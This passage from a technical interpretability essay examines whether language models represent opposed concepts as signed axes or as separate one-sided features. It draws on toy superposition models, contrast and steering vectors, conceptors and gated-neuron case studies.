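The smallest case has two features, a one-dimensional middle layer and $W = (1, -1)$. With no bias, the middle layer's value is $h = x_1 - x_2$.

| Input | $h$ | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0) |

The network rebuilds either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur at full strength, they cancel out. When both occur but one is stronger, the weaker one disappears and the stronger one shrinks.

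This arrangement produces errors only when both features are active. Suppose the features are equally important and each is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The pair's mean squared error is then $p^2/3$. If the network instead drops one feature and always outputs that feature's average, the error is $p/3 - p^2/4$, so the pair has the lower error when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.05$, the pair's error is about 0.0008, compared with 0.016 for dropping a feature. If the two features never occur together, the pair has no error, however common each feature is.

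Two features can also share a line by pointing the same way. In a comment that Elhage and colleagues published with their paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the two-feature case with no bias. When both features are dense and important, one solution sets both weights to about 0.71. The network then outputs the average of the two features for each, so the input (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5).

### Opposite directions without opposite meanings

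The 400 features in the larger experiment were independent and statistically identical, so nothing in the data made one feature the opposite of another. The network paired them only because it had too few dimensions. In the smallest case, $W = (1, -1)$ would work just as well if $x_1$ stood for Hebrew script and $x_2$ for barometric pressure as it would if they stood for "man" and "woman".

One signed latent could describe this network's middle layer perfectly, with positive values for Hebrew script and negative values for barometric pressure. An autoencoder with non-negative latents would need two. The signed description is more compact, but its two signs have unrelated meanings. The same applies to synthetic tests of signed autoencoders, such as the one by Wieciech and colleagues, in which a single latent learns to represent an opposite pair. To learn whether the signs of a real latent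 have opposite meanings, researchers have to compare the texts that give it positive values with those that give it negative values, for example in a blinded audit.

A weight that acts on both features is also weak evidence that the model treats their shared line as one concept. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a network that has to double two features that share a line. A single weight of 2, applied to $h$, doubles both. Changing this weight would change the output for both features, even if they were as unrelated as Hebrew script and barometric pressure.

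Opposite pairs can also mislead researchers who score ordinary autoencoders. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 non-negative latents on a toy network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. A common score counts a feature as found if some latent's direction is close enough to the feature's, ignoring sign, so a latent for one member of an opposite pair also counts as a match for the other. Bal reports five opposite pairs in which the matched latent never activated for one of the features. Setting the latent to zero had no effect on that feature, but steering along the latent's direction still changed it.

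### Which features become partners

Which features end up opposite each other depends partly on which ones occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions and two sets of two features, where the features in a set never occurred together. The two features in each set ended up pointing in opposite directions. When the features in a set always occurred together, they ended up at right angles. With less room, co-occurring features pointed in similar directions or merged into one. Olah and colleagues tried two sets of 100 features, with only one set active at a time, and found some very large negative overlaps between features from different sets. They call these results preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

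These results suggest that mutually exclusive concepts, including many antonyms, are the best candidates for sharing a line. For example, a sentence seldom expresses strong approval and strong disapproval of the same thing, so the two would rarely cancel. This is an inference, because the features in these experiments have no meanings.

The argument is stronger for common concepts than for rare ones. If two independent concepts each occur on one token in a thousand, they coincide on only one token in a million. Sharing a line would cause almost no error, so mutual exclusivity would be only a slight advantage. A rare concept also has far more unrelated potential partners than antonyms. Two independent concepts that each occur on 30% of tokens would coincide on 9% of them, so mutual exclusivity would be a much larger advantage.

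Two features represented in opposite directions need not be opposite in meaning, even when co-occurrence determines which features are paired. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three dimensions on two sets of three co-occurring features, and it often represented each feature in the direction opposite to one from the other set. They illustrate such sets with parts of animals (fur, ears, eyes) and parts of buildings (corners, windows, doors). A network trained on those features could represent fur and windows in opposite directions.

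### Features that can be negative

Suppose a feature ranges from −1 to 1, like a gender axis with "woman" at −1 and "man" at 1. With one dimension and $W = 1$, an input of −0.6 gives $h = -0.6$. The middle layer holds the correct value, but the ReLU then sets the output to 0. The toy model can store the feature's negative values but cannot output them unless the ReLU is removed.

A signed feature also uses both directions of a dimension. With $W = (1, -1)$ and a first feature that can be negative, the inputs $(-1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both give $h = -1$, so no decoder can distinguish them. One dimension can therefore hold either one signed feature or two one-sided features that rarely coincide, and the activations can be the same in both cases.

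A network can switch between these two forms from one layer to the next. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with six hidden ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of three features that ranged from −1 to 1. For each feature, the network learned one neuron that computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ and another that computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$, and it added the two. Two non-negative latents would therefore accurately describe how the hidden layer represents each feature, even though the input represents it on a signed axis.

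Training can also produce a signed axis that is not in the input. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to name the compass direction from one large American city to another. The input identified the cities but did not include their coordinates, yet the network's vectors for the cities contained both coordinates. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the positions of the others with an R-squared of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only those directions lowered it to 22%.

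East and west are true opposites, and this network needs them on one axis because the answer depends on the difference between two positions. Prieto and colleagues call such a feature value-coding, whereas a presence-coding feature indicates whether something is there. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so co-occurrence could not have produced the map. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry of a group of features follows their co-occurrence. If it does, the geometry probably results from compression; if not, the model may have learned a value that it needs for its task.

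### Features that occur together in real text

Most of the experiments by Elhage and colleagues used independent features, whereas words in real text co-occur in complicated patterns. Prieto and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of network on Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out function words such as prepositions, and divided the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs. The input for each block was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones marking which of these words it contained. The features in this "bag of words" are correlated as they are in real text, but the researcher still knows what every feature is.

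The output for word $i$ is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\right)$$

where the sum is the interference from other words. If features are independent, this is noise, and the network does best to make it small or negative. In text, however, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive overlap between the two can move the output in the right direction. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network returned about 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out blocks that contained "Christmas", the other words brought the output closer to 1. When related words appeared without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

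Interference helps most when a few patterns of co-occurrence explain most of the variation in the data. The network can then partly reconstruct a word from the words that usually appear with it, using smaller weights than it would need to store each word separately. These solutions were therefore more common with few dimensions or with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by topic. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

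In a smaller experiment, the arrangement of features depended on how many dimensions the network had. The 12 artificial features behaved like months, in that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged them in a circle. With six to ten, it formed opposite pairs of features that seldom occurred together, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension. Six dimensions are just enough to fit 12 features as opposite pairs. The circle also placed months half a year apart opposite each other, so January and July alone could look like the two ends of a straight axis.

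The study implies that a model short of space may give related concepts similar directions. For opposed concepts, the implication depends on what the feature represents. The words "hot" and "cold" often appear in the same passages, for example about weather or cooking, so a bag-of-words network would probably give them similar directions. But a bowl of soup is rarely both hot and cold, so if a language model represents the soup's temperature at a particular token, the two states could be opposite directions on one line. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

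### From toy networks to language models

These experiments show that two features can take opposite directions without having opposite meanings, but not how often this happens in a language model. That depends on the features' sparsity, their importance and the number of features per dimension, which researchers set in a toy network but don't know for a real one. Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably occurs in real networks, but they are much less certain about its geometry, which they suspect is partly specific to their toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that a different training objective can produce large blocks of overlapping features instead of the small shapes that form in the ReLU model.

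Features can also seem to share dimensions because the network hasn't trained long enough. Bal trained a network with as many dimensions as features at 99% sparsity. About 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. In the shorter run, the network had seen each feature too rarely to finish learning it. A language model may also have seen many rare concepts too few times to learn them fully.

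Large models also differ from toy models in the number of features they store. A model with 4,000 dimensions can have at most 8,000 directions with no positive overlap. If it stores millions of features, as the largest sparse autoencoders suggest, positive overlaps are unavoidable, and the main reason for exactly opposite pairs in the toy model no longer applies. Bal's network with eight features per dimension had already lost its clear pairs at the highest sparsity. Accidental opposites might therefore be rarer in a large model than in a toy one, although this too is an inference.

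Finally, the toy model passes every output through a ReLU, which makes negative interference harmless. In a transformer, the neurons that read the residual stream have a similar cut-off, but attention layers first read it through linear maps, which keep the negative response to an opposite feature. That response may be useful when the feature opposite "man" is "woman", but when it is something unrelated, such as Hebrew script, the response is an error that later steps have to correct.

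## Contrast directions found from labelled examples

Researchers can label texts, such as positive and negative sentences, and compute a contrast direction from a language model's activations on them. They use labels because they cannot look up the model's features as they can in a toy network. The direction often classifies new texts well, and adding it to the activations or subtracting it often changes the model's output, but neither result shows whether the model has one signed axis or two one-sided features.

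### Computing and testing the direction

With $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ for the mean activation vectors of the two classes, the contrast direction is

$$\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$$

The researcher has to choose a layer and a token position. Some studies use the last token before the model answers, while others average over all the tokens in a sentence.

A researcher can test how well the direction classifies new texts by projecting their activations onto $\delta$ and checking whether the two classes fall on different sides of a threshold. The new texts should come from a different source, because the direction may reflect the topic or wording of the original examples. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, ran such a test on five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used a single direction, a version of $\delta$ that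 gives less weight to dimensions in which texts of the same class vary. For sentiment, they fitted it to reviews from two websites and classified reviews from a third with 87 to 95% accuracy. For first-person sentences that did or did not express a symptom of depression, accuracy on unseen symptoms was 95 to 99%. For tweets supporting or opposing something, such as feminism or atheism, accuracy on an unseen topic was only 57 to 65%, where guessing would give 50%.

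To test the direction by steering, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \beta\,\delta$$

A positive $\beta$ should push the output towards the first class and a negative $\beta$ towards the second. If steering works, the model uses something that lies along the line. But $\mu_- + \delta$ equals $\mu_+$ for any two groups of texts, so adding the full vector moves the average of the second group exactly onto the average of the first, and subtracting it does the reverse. Steering should therefore work with both signs whenever the later layers respond to the difference between the groups, however the model represents that difference.

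### Sentiment, truth and validity

Two 2023 studies made this method popular for two-ended concepts. Tigges and colleagues reported a linear direction for sentiment, and Marks and Tegmark reported one for truth. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* recounts that steering along the truth direction led models to treat false statements as true, and steering the other way led them to treat true statements as false.

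That paper steered with both signs, in models from the Qwen and Gemma families. It used 1,280 syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Each was either valid or invalid, and its conclusion was either true or false in the real world. The models tended to confuse validity with the truth of the conclusion. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly classified every valid argument with a true conclusion in the test set, but only 61% of the valid arguments with a false one.

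The study took activations from the last token before the answer and grouped them by the model's own answers, not the correct ones. It added the validity vector at full length where the model had answered "invalid" and subtracted it where the model had answered "valid". This flipped nearly every answer in late layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and almost none in early layers. A plausibility vector, computed from true and false statements, gave similar results on its own task.

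The paper reports a single flip rate that combines both signs. A rate near 1 means that neither sign fails often. But at 0.75, the threshold above which the paper treats a layer as steerable, the vector could flip every case of one answer and only half the cases of the other, if the two answers were equally common.

One vector controls both answers, which is evidence for a signed axis. But the task allows only two answers, and the activations come from just before the model chooses between them, so the vector might represent the coming answer and not a concept of validity that the model also uses elsewhere. It is not a general direction for positive answers, though, because in the study's control tasks the vectors for two other binary judgments, harmful or harmless and broader or narrower term, had cosines with it of between −0.17 and 0.13. The plausibility vector had cosines of 0.48 to 0.64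 with the validity vector, and also flipped validity answers in some late layers. The two concepts may really overlap in the model, but "valid" and "true" are also similar words, which could account for part of the overlap.

The study computed another vector by subtracting the mean activation for the plausibility task from the mean for the validity task. Adding 1.5 times this vector at one layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reduced the influence of plausibility on its validity judgments from 0.348 to 0.072, on a scale where 1 means that plausibility determines every answer. Subtracting the means gave a signed direction even though judging arguments and judging statements are not opposites.

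### One contrast direction, several neutral points

Suppose the average activation is $(1, 1)$ for texts about men and $(1, -1)$ for texts about women. Subtracting the second from the first gives the contrast direction $(0, 2)$. This difference alone doesn't show whether the two classes are opposites, because that depends on the neutral point from which a researcher measures them.

| Neutral point | Displacement of "man" | Displacement of "woman" | Cosine between them |
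|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | −0.6 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.6 |

Man and woman are exact opposites when measured from $(1, 0)$, as in arrangement (a), the signed axis. They are perpendicular when measured from $(0, 0)$, as in arrangement (c), two one-sided features that aren't opposites. The contrast direction is $(0, 2)$ in every row.

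Both neutral points are reasonable. If the first coordinate represents "person", then $(1, 0)$ is the activation for a person of unstated gender and $(0, 0)$ is the activation for a text about something else, such as a bridge. Using the unstated person as the comparison for gender, which may seem the obvious choice, would not distinguish a model with a person feature and a signed gender axis from a model with two one-sided features, $(1, 1)$ for man and $(1, -1)$ for woman. The second model could represent a person of unstated gender by activating each feature at half strength, which also gives $(1, 0)$.

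More generally, let $s$ be half the distance between the two class means and $r$ the distance from the neutral point to their midpoint. If the neutral point is equally far from both means, the cosine between the displacements is

$$\frac{r^2 - s^2}{r^2 + s^2}$$

The classes look opposed only when the neutral point is closer to the midpoint than the class means are. Any consistent difference between the neutral texts and both classes, such as length or topic, increases $r$ and pushes the cosine towards 1, so a careless choice of neutral texts can hide a real signed axis.

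Steering both ways does not settle the matter either. Suppose the model has the two one-sided features and reads them with

$$\text{man} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}\right), \qquad \text{woman} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2}\right)$$

Adding $(0, 2)$ to a neutral text at $(0, 0)$ gives readings of 1 for man and 0 for woman, and subtracting it instead swaps the two readings. The contrast direction steers this model equally well toward man or woman, even though the model has no gender axis.

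A vector computed from only one pole is more informative. In the same model, the displacement from $(0, 0)$ to man is $(1, 1)$. Subtracting it from the neutral point gives $(-1, -1)$, where both readings are 0, so removing "man" does not produce "woman". On a signed axis with its neutral point at the midpoint, the same procedure would produce "woman". The result also depends on the neutral point, because starting from $(1, 0)$ the test would produce "woman" even in the model with two one-sided features. No neutral point lets the test distinguish a signed axis from arrangement (b), because the activations can be identical in both.

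### Neutral sentences in real models

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues wrote several kinds of neutral sentence for the same topics. For a positive sentence about an engaging film, one neutral version described watching the film in the evening, and another described having no strong feelings about it. For a symptom of depression, they wrote one sentence about ordinary functioning, one explicitly denying the symptom, and one about flourishing, which served as the opposite pole. They warn that flourishing may not be the psychological opposite of depression.

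They then fitted each contrast direction on some topics and compared it with the direction for the same contrast on unseen topics. The table shows the average squared cosine between the two directions, as a percentage.

| Contrast | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 41 | 24 |
| Positive minus factual neutral | 37 | 53 |
| Positive minus "no strong feelings" | 76 | 88 |
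| Left minus right | 6 | 14 |
| Left minus factual neutral | 65 | 62 |
| Left minus undecided | 64 | 58 |
| Depression minus flourishing | 22 | 23 |
| Depression minus ordinary functioning | 30 | 35 |
| Depression minus explicit absence | 68 | 80 |

The left-right direction carries over poorly to new policies, while the direction from a neutral sentence to a left-leaning one carries over well. The neutral-to-left direction probably captures the expression of a preference, so this result doesn't show that left-leaning views form a well-defined one-sided feature. In the examples that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues give, the left-leaning and right-leaning sentences both begin by stating what the writer favours, whereas the factual sentence only mentions that proposals are under discussion. Subtracting one pole from the other removes what they share, and the little that remains differs from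 policy to policy. Each unseen contrast also uses only a few sentences, so noise lowers all the figures.

In a second experiment, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how far each direction moves the score of a linear readout they had trained to tell the two poles apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, a step along the direction from flourishing to depression raised the depression score by 0.21, while a step of the same length along the direction from ordinary functioning to depression raised it by 0.077. When the neutral point was explicit absence instead of ordinary functioning, the step from neutral raised the score by only 0.014, compared with 0.206 for the matching step from flourishing.

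In all 30 combinations of model, concept and neutral sentence that Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues report, the step from neutral had less than half the effect of the step from the opposite pole. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the step from neutral towards left-leaning policies even moved the score slightly to the right. If the neutral sentences lay between the poles on a single line, both kinds of step would point the same way and have the same effect.

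They also computed the direction from the neutral mean to the midpoint of the two poles. Along this direction, both poles were on the same side of the point halfway between the neutral mean and that midpoint in 119 of 120 fits. If the neutral mean were on the line between the poles but off-centre, the poles would be on opposite sides of that halfway point.

These results count against the simplest picture, in which a sentence without sentiment is at zero on the sentiment axis. They fit arrangement (c), but they also fit a signed axis combined with a separate feature for expressing any opinion or feeling. Both poles would share that feature, just as man and woman share the "person" coordinate in the example. The neutral sentences in the study differ from the others in both respects, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right.

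### Fitting both poles together

A single line also ignores the variation among texts of the same class. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues study an alternative, the conceptor, a matrix that keeps the directions in which a set of activations varies most and shrinks the rest. If $R$ is the covariance matrix of the activations (measured from some chosen centre) and $\lambda$ a positive constant, the conceptor is

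$$C = R\,(R + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

A conceptor multiplies the coefficient along a direction with variance $v$ by $v/(v + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its coefficient, and one with variance 1 keeps 50%. Flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output, so a conceptor treats both ends of a direction alike.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, compared fits to both poles with fits to one. For sentiment in two Gemma models, the ten main directions of the activations from both poles contained at least 95% of the contrast direction, measured by squared length. The ten main directions from either pole alone contained about 10%.

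This looks like evidence that the poles belong together, but the calculation almost guarantees it. For two classes of equal size, the covariance of the combined activations is

$$R_{\mathrm{pool}} = R_{\mathrm{within}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\delta\delta^\top$$

where $R_{\mathrm{within}}$ is the average covariance inside the classes. The contrast direction enters the fit as a term of its own, whether the classes are man and woman or Hebrew script and barometric pressure.

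The later paper by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues shows how much the gap depends on the centre. It tested whether 20 directions contained the contrast for a group of texts left out of the fit. For sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, when each fit used its own mean as the centre, the figure was 75.5% for both poles together, 52.3% for positive texts alone and 48.4% for negative texts alone. With a shared centre, the figures were 75.4%, 78.1% and 80.2%. Fitting to one pole then did slightly better than fitting to both, because a single pole's mean, measured from the midpoint, already lies along the contrast direction. In the man-woman example, the man texts are at $(0, 1)$ measured from $(1, 0)$, but at $(0, 0)$ measured from their own mean, so their gender component is zero.

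The later paper also measured how steering affects each pole. Adding the contrast direction improved the score of positive texts by 0.294 on average and worsened that of negative texts by exactly the same amount. This symmetry follows from the linear readout, under which the same step changes every score equally, so it is not a finding about the models.

A better test is to increase each text's distance from the midpoint of the line, so that a text near the positive end moves further towards that end and a text near the negative end moves the other way. On average, this strengthened both poles in all 30 combinations of model, concept and neutral set (here the neutral set affected only the size of the step). The result was less reliable in individual test groups, where both poles improved in 76 of 120 cases, compared with 112 for a conceptor with 20 directions.

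The failures came from fits in which the classes were poorly separated. In 25 of 60 fits, the distance between the class means accounted for at least half of the variance along the line, and amplification strengthened both poles in all 25. In the other 35, variation within the classes accounted for more than half of the variance, and amplification strengthened both poles in only 13. So two labelled groups often don't form separate clusters, even along the best line between them.

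Success on a readout did not carry over to generated text. Another language model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and judged which expressed the input's own pole more strongly. Amplification along the contrast direction won 11.8% of comparisons and simple addition won 13.4%, while two versions of the conceptor won 47.1% and 50.1%. Just asking the model to express the pole more strongly won 74.4%.

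The poles also responded unequally, with the better conceptor winning 41.3% of comparisons for left-leaning statements and 34.8% for right-leaning ones. In the earlier paper, a political conceptor raised Gemma-2-2B's average probability of choosing a left-leaning answer from 0.64 to 0.80. A conceptor has no preferred sign, so it tends to strengthen the end that the model already favours. The difference between left and right may come from the models' starting position rather than from different representations of the two ends.

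In the earlier paper's steering comparison, the baseline called "DiffMean" is the average of both poles minus the average of random sentences. In the man-woman example with random sentences at $(0, 0)$, that vector would be $(1, 0)$, which is perpendicular to gender. Conceptors outperformed this baseline (for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, they moved 68% of prompts towards the target, against 56%), but that result is not evidence about contrast directions between opposite poles. The interpretation of other comparisons with difference-in-means, such as Zhu and colleagues' test of AbsTopK or the steering benchmark AxBench, also depends on which two groups the researchers subtracted.

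### When steering fails or works unequally

Contrast directions fail for many concepts. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested five models on 24 families of prompts with two possible classes of answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for a continent raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For families about odd and even numbers, the change was typically below 0.01.

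Billa could predict much of this difference with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and checks whether the correct token ranks first. The correlation between this measure and the strength of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts. A concept can be present even when its score is low. For prompts about capital cities in Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens recovered at most 28% of the answers, but a small neural network trained on the activations recovered all of them. Failed steering is therefore weak evidence against a signed axis, because the activations may encode the concept in a form that the output step cannot yet decode at that layer.

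Contrast directions also tend to steer more strongly when the two classes separate clearly. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared length of the contrast direction by the variance within the classes. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly the vector steered. To find out why, they built artificial activations around a known direction. When the ratio was higher, the contrast direction tended to be closer to the true one (rank correlation 0.91). Because the artificial data contained a true direction by design, this result shows when subtraction recovers an existing direction, but not whether a real model has one.

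Other work suggests that there is often no unique direction to recover. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For the same behaviour, different styles of prompt gave contrast vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. Braun suspects that this is because the behaviours have non-linear representations, which a single line can only approximate, rather than because noise from the prompts shifts each vector away from one signed axis.

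Results also differ between texts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, attribute this to overlap between concepts. A steering vector usually contains small amounts of other concepts, which help or hinder depending on what the text already contains. They argue that two vectors equally close to the ideal direction can therefore affect the same text differently. They still treat each concept as a straight direction, so uneven results across texts are compatible with a signed axis.

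None of these results directly shows whether adding a vector works better than subtracting it. Billa only added vectors. Bhattarai and Alhanai fitted one straight line to the effects across steering strengths, and the validity study pooled its additions and subtractions. A vector that worked well with one sign and poorly with the other could score high in Billa's study and middling in the other two.

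Even separate figures for each sign could mislead, because the size of an effect depends on the model's starting probability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) models steering as a shift in the log-odds of a concept, the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.90 of giving a positive answer. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises this to about 0.985, a gain of less than 0.09. Subtracting 2 lowers it to about 0.55, a loss of 0.35. A researcher who compared only the probabilities would conclude that subtraction works four times as well, even though both steps change the log-odds by the same amount.

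For five personality traits and attitudes in Llama-3.1-8B, their model's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. But their model's scale runs from a concept to its absence. The low end of the psychopathy scale includes any behaviour that doesn't match the trait, from ordinary indifference to unusual kindness. So a vector can raise and lower the log-odds of a behaviour by equal amounts without having an opposite concept at its negative end.

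## Single neurons that carry information below zero

A researcher computes a contrast direction by subtracting the average activations of two groups of texts, so the direction depends on which groups they choose. The model computes a neuron's value for every token without any such choice. A neuron whose positive and negative values have opposite effects would therefore be better evidence for a signed axis than a contrast direction.

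### The sentiment neuron

The best-known candidate comes from a recurrent network, an older kind of language model. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. It read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time, updated a memory of 4,096 units, and predicted the next byte. To analyse the memory, they passed each unit's value through tanh, which limits it to between −1 and 1, so every unit could be positive or negative.

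They found the unit while training a classifier on these 4,096 values to separate positive reviews from negative ones. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights helped when there were few labelled examples, which suggested that most of the units were irrelevant to the task. They then checked how much each unit contributed and found a single one that tracked sentiment. Its final values on IMDB film reviews formed two peaks, one for each class. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

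Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The samples for 1 were full of praise, while those for −1 contained complaints about missing parts and poor fit. The control was imperfect, since some of the negative samples also contained praise. Radford and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. They reported random samples but did not measure a success rate.

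This unit comes close to arrangement (a), the signed axis, because it is one number, each end matches a pole, and changing it in either direction shifts the output to match. But the IMDB reviews in the test were all positive or negative, so they don't show where neutral text would fall. In a collection of reviews, a text without praise is also likely to be a complaint, so −1 could mean only that praise is absent. The result also may not carry over to transformers. Radford and colleagues speculate that their network's update rule, which acts on each unit separately, encouraged it to store a concept in a single unit.

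### Negative inputs to ReLU, GELU and SiLU

A transformer's neurons are in the MLP part of each layer. In the simplest design, a neuron computes a weighted sum of its input, the pre-activation $a$, and applies an activation function to it. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds this to the residual stream. Older models often used ReLU, while most newer ones use GELU or SiLU (also called Swish):

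$$\mathrm{GELU}(a) = a\,\Phi(a), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

Here $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $a$.

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.996 | 2.858 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.154 | −0.189 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | −0.269 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.142 |

A ReLU neuron outputs zero for both −0.5 and −3, so later layers can't distinguish them. Its gradient is also zero for both, so the neuron learns nothing from that token. If its pre-activation is negative on every token, it stops learning altogether. GELU and SiLU avoid this problem because their gradients are nonzero for almost all negative inputs. Model developers adopted them because they improved training, not to make both signs of a neuron meaningful.

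The negative outputs are also small. GELU never goes below about −0.17 and SiLU never below about −0.28. Both return towards zero as the pre-activation becomes more negative, so SiLU gives about −0.19 at both −0.5 and −2.5. A neuron with either activation can therefore add a large multiple of its output vector but subtract only a small one, so it is poorly suited to writing a signed axis with two equally strong ends.

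### How gated neurons produce either sign

Many recent models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which do not have this limit. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the vector that such a neuron adds to the residual stream as

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\mathrm{gate}} \cdot x)\;(w_{\mathrm{in}} \cdot x)\;w_{\mathrm{out}}$$

where $x$ is the input and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ the output vector. The neuron has two pre-activations, one from the gate weights and one from the input weights. Only the first goes through SiLU, so the second can be any positive or negative number. The sign of the product depends on both.

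| Gate pre-activation | Input pre-activation | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |

The neuron can add or subtract its output vector with equal strength when the gate is positive. A negative gate reverses the sign and weakens the effect.

The choice of which sign to call positive is arbitrary, because reversing the signs of both $w_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $w_{\mathrm{out}}$ leaves the neuron's effect unchanged, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*. Their two papers describe the same neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B with opposite signs. The description below follows the later paper, in which the neuron's output vector promotes the word "again".

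Across 20 million tokens, the neuron's gate pre-activation was positive and its input pre-activation negative 67.7% of the time. In this case the neuron subtracts "again", and in the strongest examples the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". Both pre-activations were negative on 17.34% of tokens. Their product is then positive, so the neuron adds "again", and in the strongest examples "again" was often the correct or a plausible next word, such as after "once". The neuron also added "again" when both pre-activations were positive, but Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in those texts.

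The neuron's positive side mixes two kinds of context, and only the weaker one has a clear interpretation. The products for the "once again" texts peaked at 1.58, while those for the texts without a pattern peaked at 3.48. A researcher who read only the texts with the largest positive products would therefore have missed the clearest pattern.

This neuron's negative side makes "again" less likely but doesn't make "meanwhile" more likely, so the neuron isn't an axis between the two words. The earlier paper suggests that the neuron may stop the model from predicting "again" where a similar word belongs. Another neuron in the same model promotes "when" with one sign and suppresses it with the other, depending on whether the context calls for an expression of time. In both cases, the two signs have opposite effects on one word but don't represent opposite concepts.

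Gerstner and Schütze examined six neurons in detail in the earlier paper. For many of them, the largest activation of one sign was much larger than the largest of the other sign, and often easier to interpret. They chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers, so the six don't show how common these patterns are.

### Removing the negative values

These case studies describe when negative values occur, but not whether the model depends on them. In *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing negative pre-activations from a small group of neurons that they call Wasserstein neurons.

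To find Wasserstein neurons, they fed Wikipedia text into a model and recorded every neuron's pre-activations. They rescaled each neuron's values to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard Gaussian, which measures how far the values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Most neurons are fairly close to a Gaussian, and the Wasserstein neurons are the few furthest from it. These neurons also tend to give very different pre-activations to similar inputs. In the layers that Kong and colleagues studied, the unusual part of these neurons' distributions lies mostly below zero.

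The intervention replaced each negative pre-activation with zero just before the activation function:

$$a' = \max(a, 0)$$

Kong and colleagues did this to the top 1% of neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base. All three models have gated neurons, and the intervention changed only the gate. It therefore removed the cases in the last two rows of the gated table, where the gate is negative, but not the large negative products in the second row.

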